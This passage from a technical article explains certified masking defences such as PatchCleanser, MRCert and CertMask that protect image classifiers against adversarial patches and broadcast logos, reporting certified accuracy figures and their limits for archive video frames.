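s = (n - p + 1)/k, rounded up, and m = p + s - 1.

For the 40-pixel logo in the running example, s is 31 and m is 70. Each mask hides 9.8 percent of the image, and two can hide nearly 20 percent. For the small broadcast logo of 18 by 21 pixels, the masks measure 52 by 54 pixels, more than seven times the logo's area. Using more masks would allow each one to be smaller but require more predictions.

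*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with such a proof. Xiang and colleagues report these results for a vision transformer on ImageNet, which had a clean accuracy of 84.8 percent without the defence:

| Largest square mark | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the image | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| 2% of the image | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| 3% of the image | 83.8% | 59.0% |

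The defence lowered clean accuracy by only about one point. The certified figure is a lower bound that holds even against an attacker who knows the network and chooses every pixel of the patch. An ordinary logo would change far fewer answers than the gap between 84 and 62 percent suggests. Certified accuracy falls further with larger marks, to 20.5 percent for a mark half the width and half the height of the image.

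PatchCleanser works poorly on some tasks. On German traffic signs with a patch covering 2.4 percent of the image, Saxena and colleagues could certify only 4.8 percent of images for an ordinary ResNet-50, because one mask can hide the symbol that distinguishes one sign from another. They then trained the network on signs covered by pairs of the defence's own masks, with extra emphasis on the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 60.0 percent, while clean accuracy with the defence fell from 96.1 to 93.7 percent. On images with real adversarial patches, accuracy with the defence was 74.6 percent before this training, slightly below the 76.6 percent achieved with no defence, and 85.7 percent after it. They used 2,000 test images and trained each network once. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) had already explored better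 training for PatchCleanser on ordinary photographs.

### Frames that already have a logo

PatchCleanser's proof requires a clean, correctly labelled image, but a television archive often has only the frame with the logo. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove that earlier masking defences can never certify such a frame if the logo has already changed the classifier's label. Covering the logo with a mask restores the original label, which then differs from the unmasked frame's label, so the check that they match fails. The defence may still return the right label, but without a proof.

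MRCert applies up to four masks to distinguish images with a harmful mark from images without one. In a test with computed patches of 16 by 16 pixels, about 0.5 percent of the image, it certified the right label for 35.1 percent of the ImageNet photographs that the patch had made the network misclassify. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser from 2024, certified none of them. On clean photographs, MRCert's certified accuracy was 57.8 percent, compared with 63.5 percent for PatchCURE, because more masks hide more of the picture. A small broadcast logo is slightly larger than these patches. With 32-pixel patches, the share of photographs for which MRCert guarantees a certificate both before and after patching fell from 38.7 to 15.6 percent.

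Speed is another limitation of PatchCleanser, which took about 0.67 seconds per image in its most accurate setting. A faster setting with fewer masks took 0.08 seconds, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3 percent. For video, Xiang and colleagues suggest applying the defence to only some of the frames.

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, claim that a single round of masking can be faster and protect better. Their masks overlap so that several, usually six, cover each possible position of the mark. If the masked copies disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the method returns that label. They report 75.5 percent certified accuracy on ImageNet for a 2 percent patch, compared with 62.1 percent for PatchCleanser.

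An attacker might design a patch that also makes a wrong label appear exactly six times. The paper's theorems concern how often the masks cover the patch, not whether this rule always picks the right label. This weakness matters less for ordinary logos, which nobody designs to exploit it, but the certified figures need independent confirmation. By the paper's formula, covering a 32-pixel patch six times with 48-pixel masks takes 1,176 masks, more than PatchCleanser's 666 predictions.

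An archive may also give each frame several labels, such as "stadium", "crowd" and "football". *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends certification to multi-label classifiers by proving how many correct labels, at minimum, will survive any patch of the stated size.

### Long marks and second logos

The guarantee requires a single mask to cover the whole mark, so long marks need masks that hide much of the image. The Chinese watermark in ImageNet-W fills a strip of about 216 by 36 pixels. By PatchCleanser's formula, a set of 36 rectangular masks for that strip would need each mask to be 217 by 67 pixels, and two of them could hide 58 percent of the image. If the mark's shape is unknown, the masks have to allow for every shape it might have. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 68.2 percent for a square covering 1 percent of the image and 49.8 percent for any rectangle of that area.

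The earlier proof assumed a single mark, so it no longer applies when a second logo appears in another corner. A mask that covers one mark, such as the channel's logo, leaves the other, such as a rating icon, visible. If either mark alone is enough to produce the same wrong label, all 36 copies can agree on that label, and the method returns it in the first step.

Xiang and colleagues handle two marks by using pairs of masks instead of single masks. Certifying an image then means checking combinations of up to four masks, and 36 mask positions give 66,711 combinations. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 45.8 percent for two patches that each covered 1 percent of the image, compared with 63.2 percent for one patch that covered 2 percent. Zhou and colleagues found that neither PatchCURE nor a competing method could certify any 224 by 224 image against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels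 or larger.

Fewer masks are needed when the possible positions of a mark are known. If a single logo may sit in any of four corners, four masks are enough, and a proof of robustness takes 10 predictions instead of 666. None of the four masks covers the centre, where hiding the object would do the most damage. If several corners may have logos at once, masking all four in every image gives the same guarantee as masking one known position, and takes one prediction per image.
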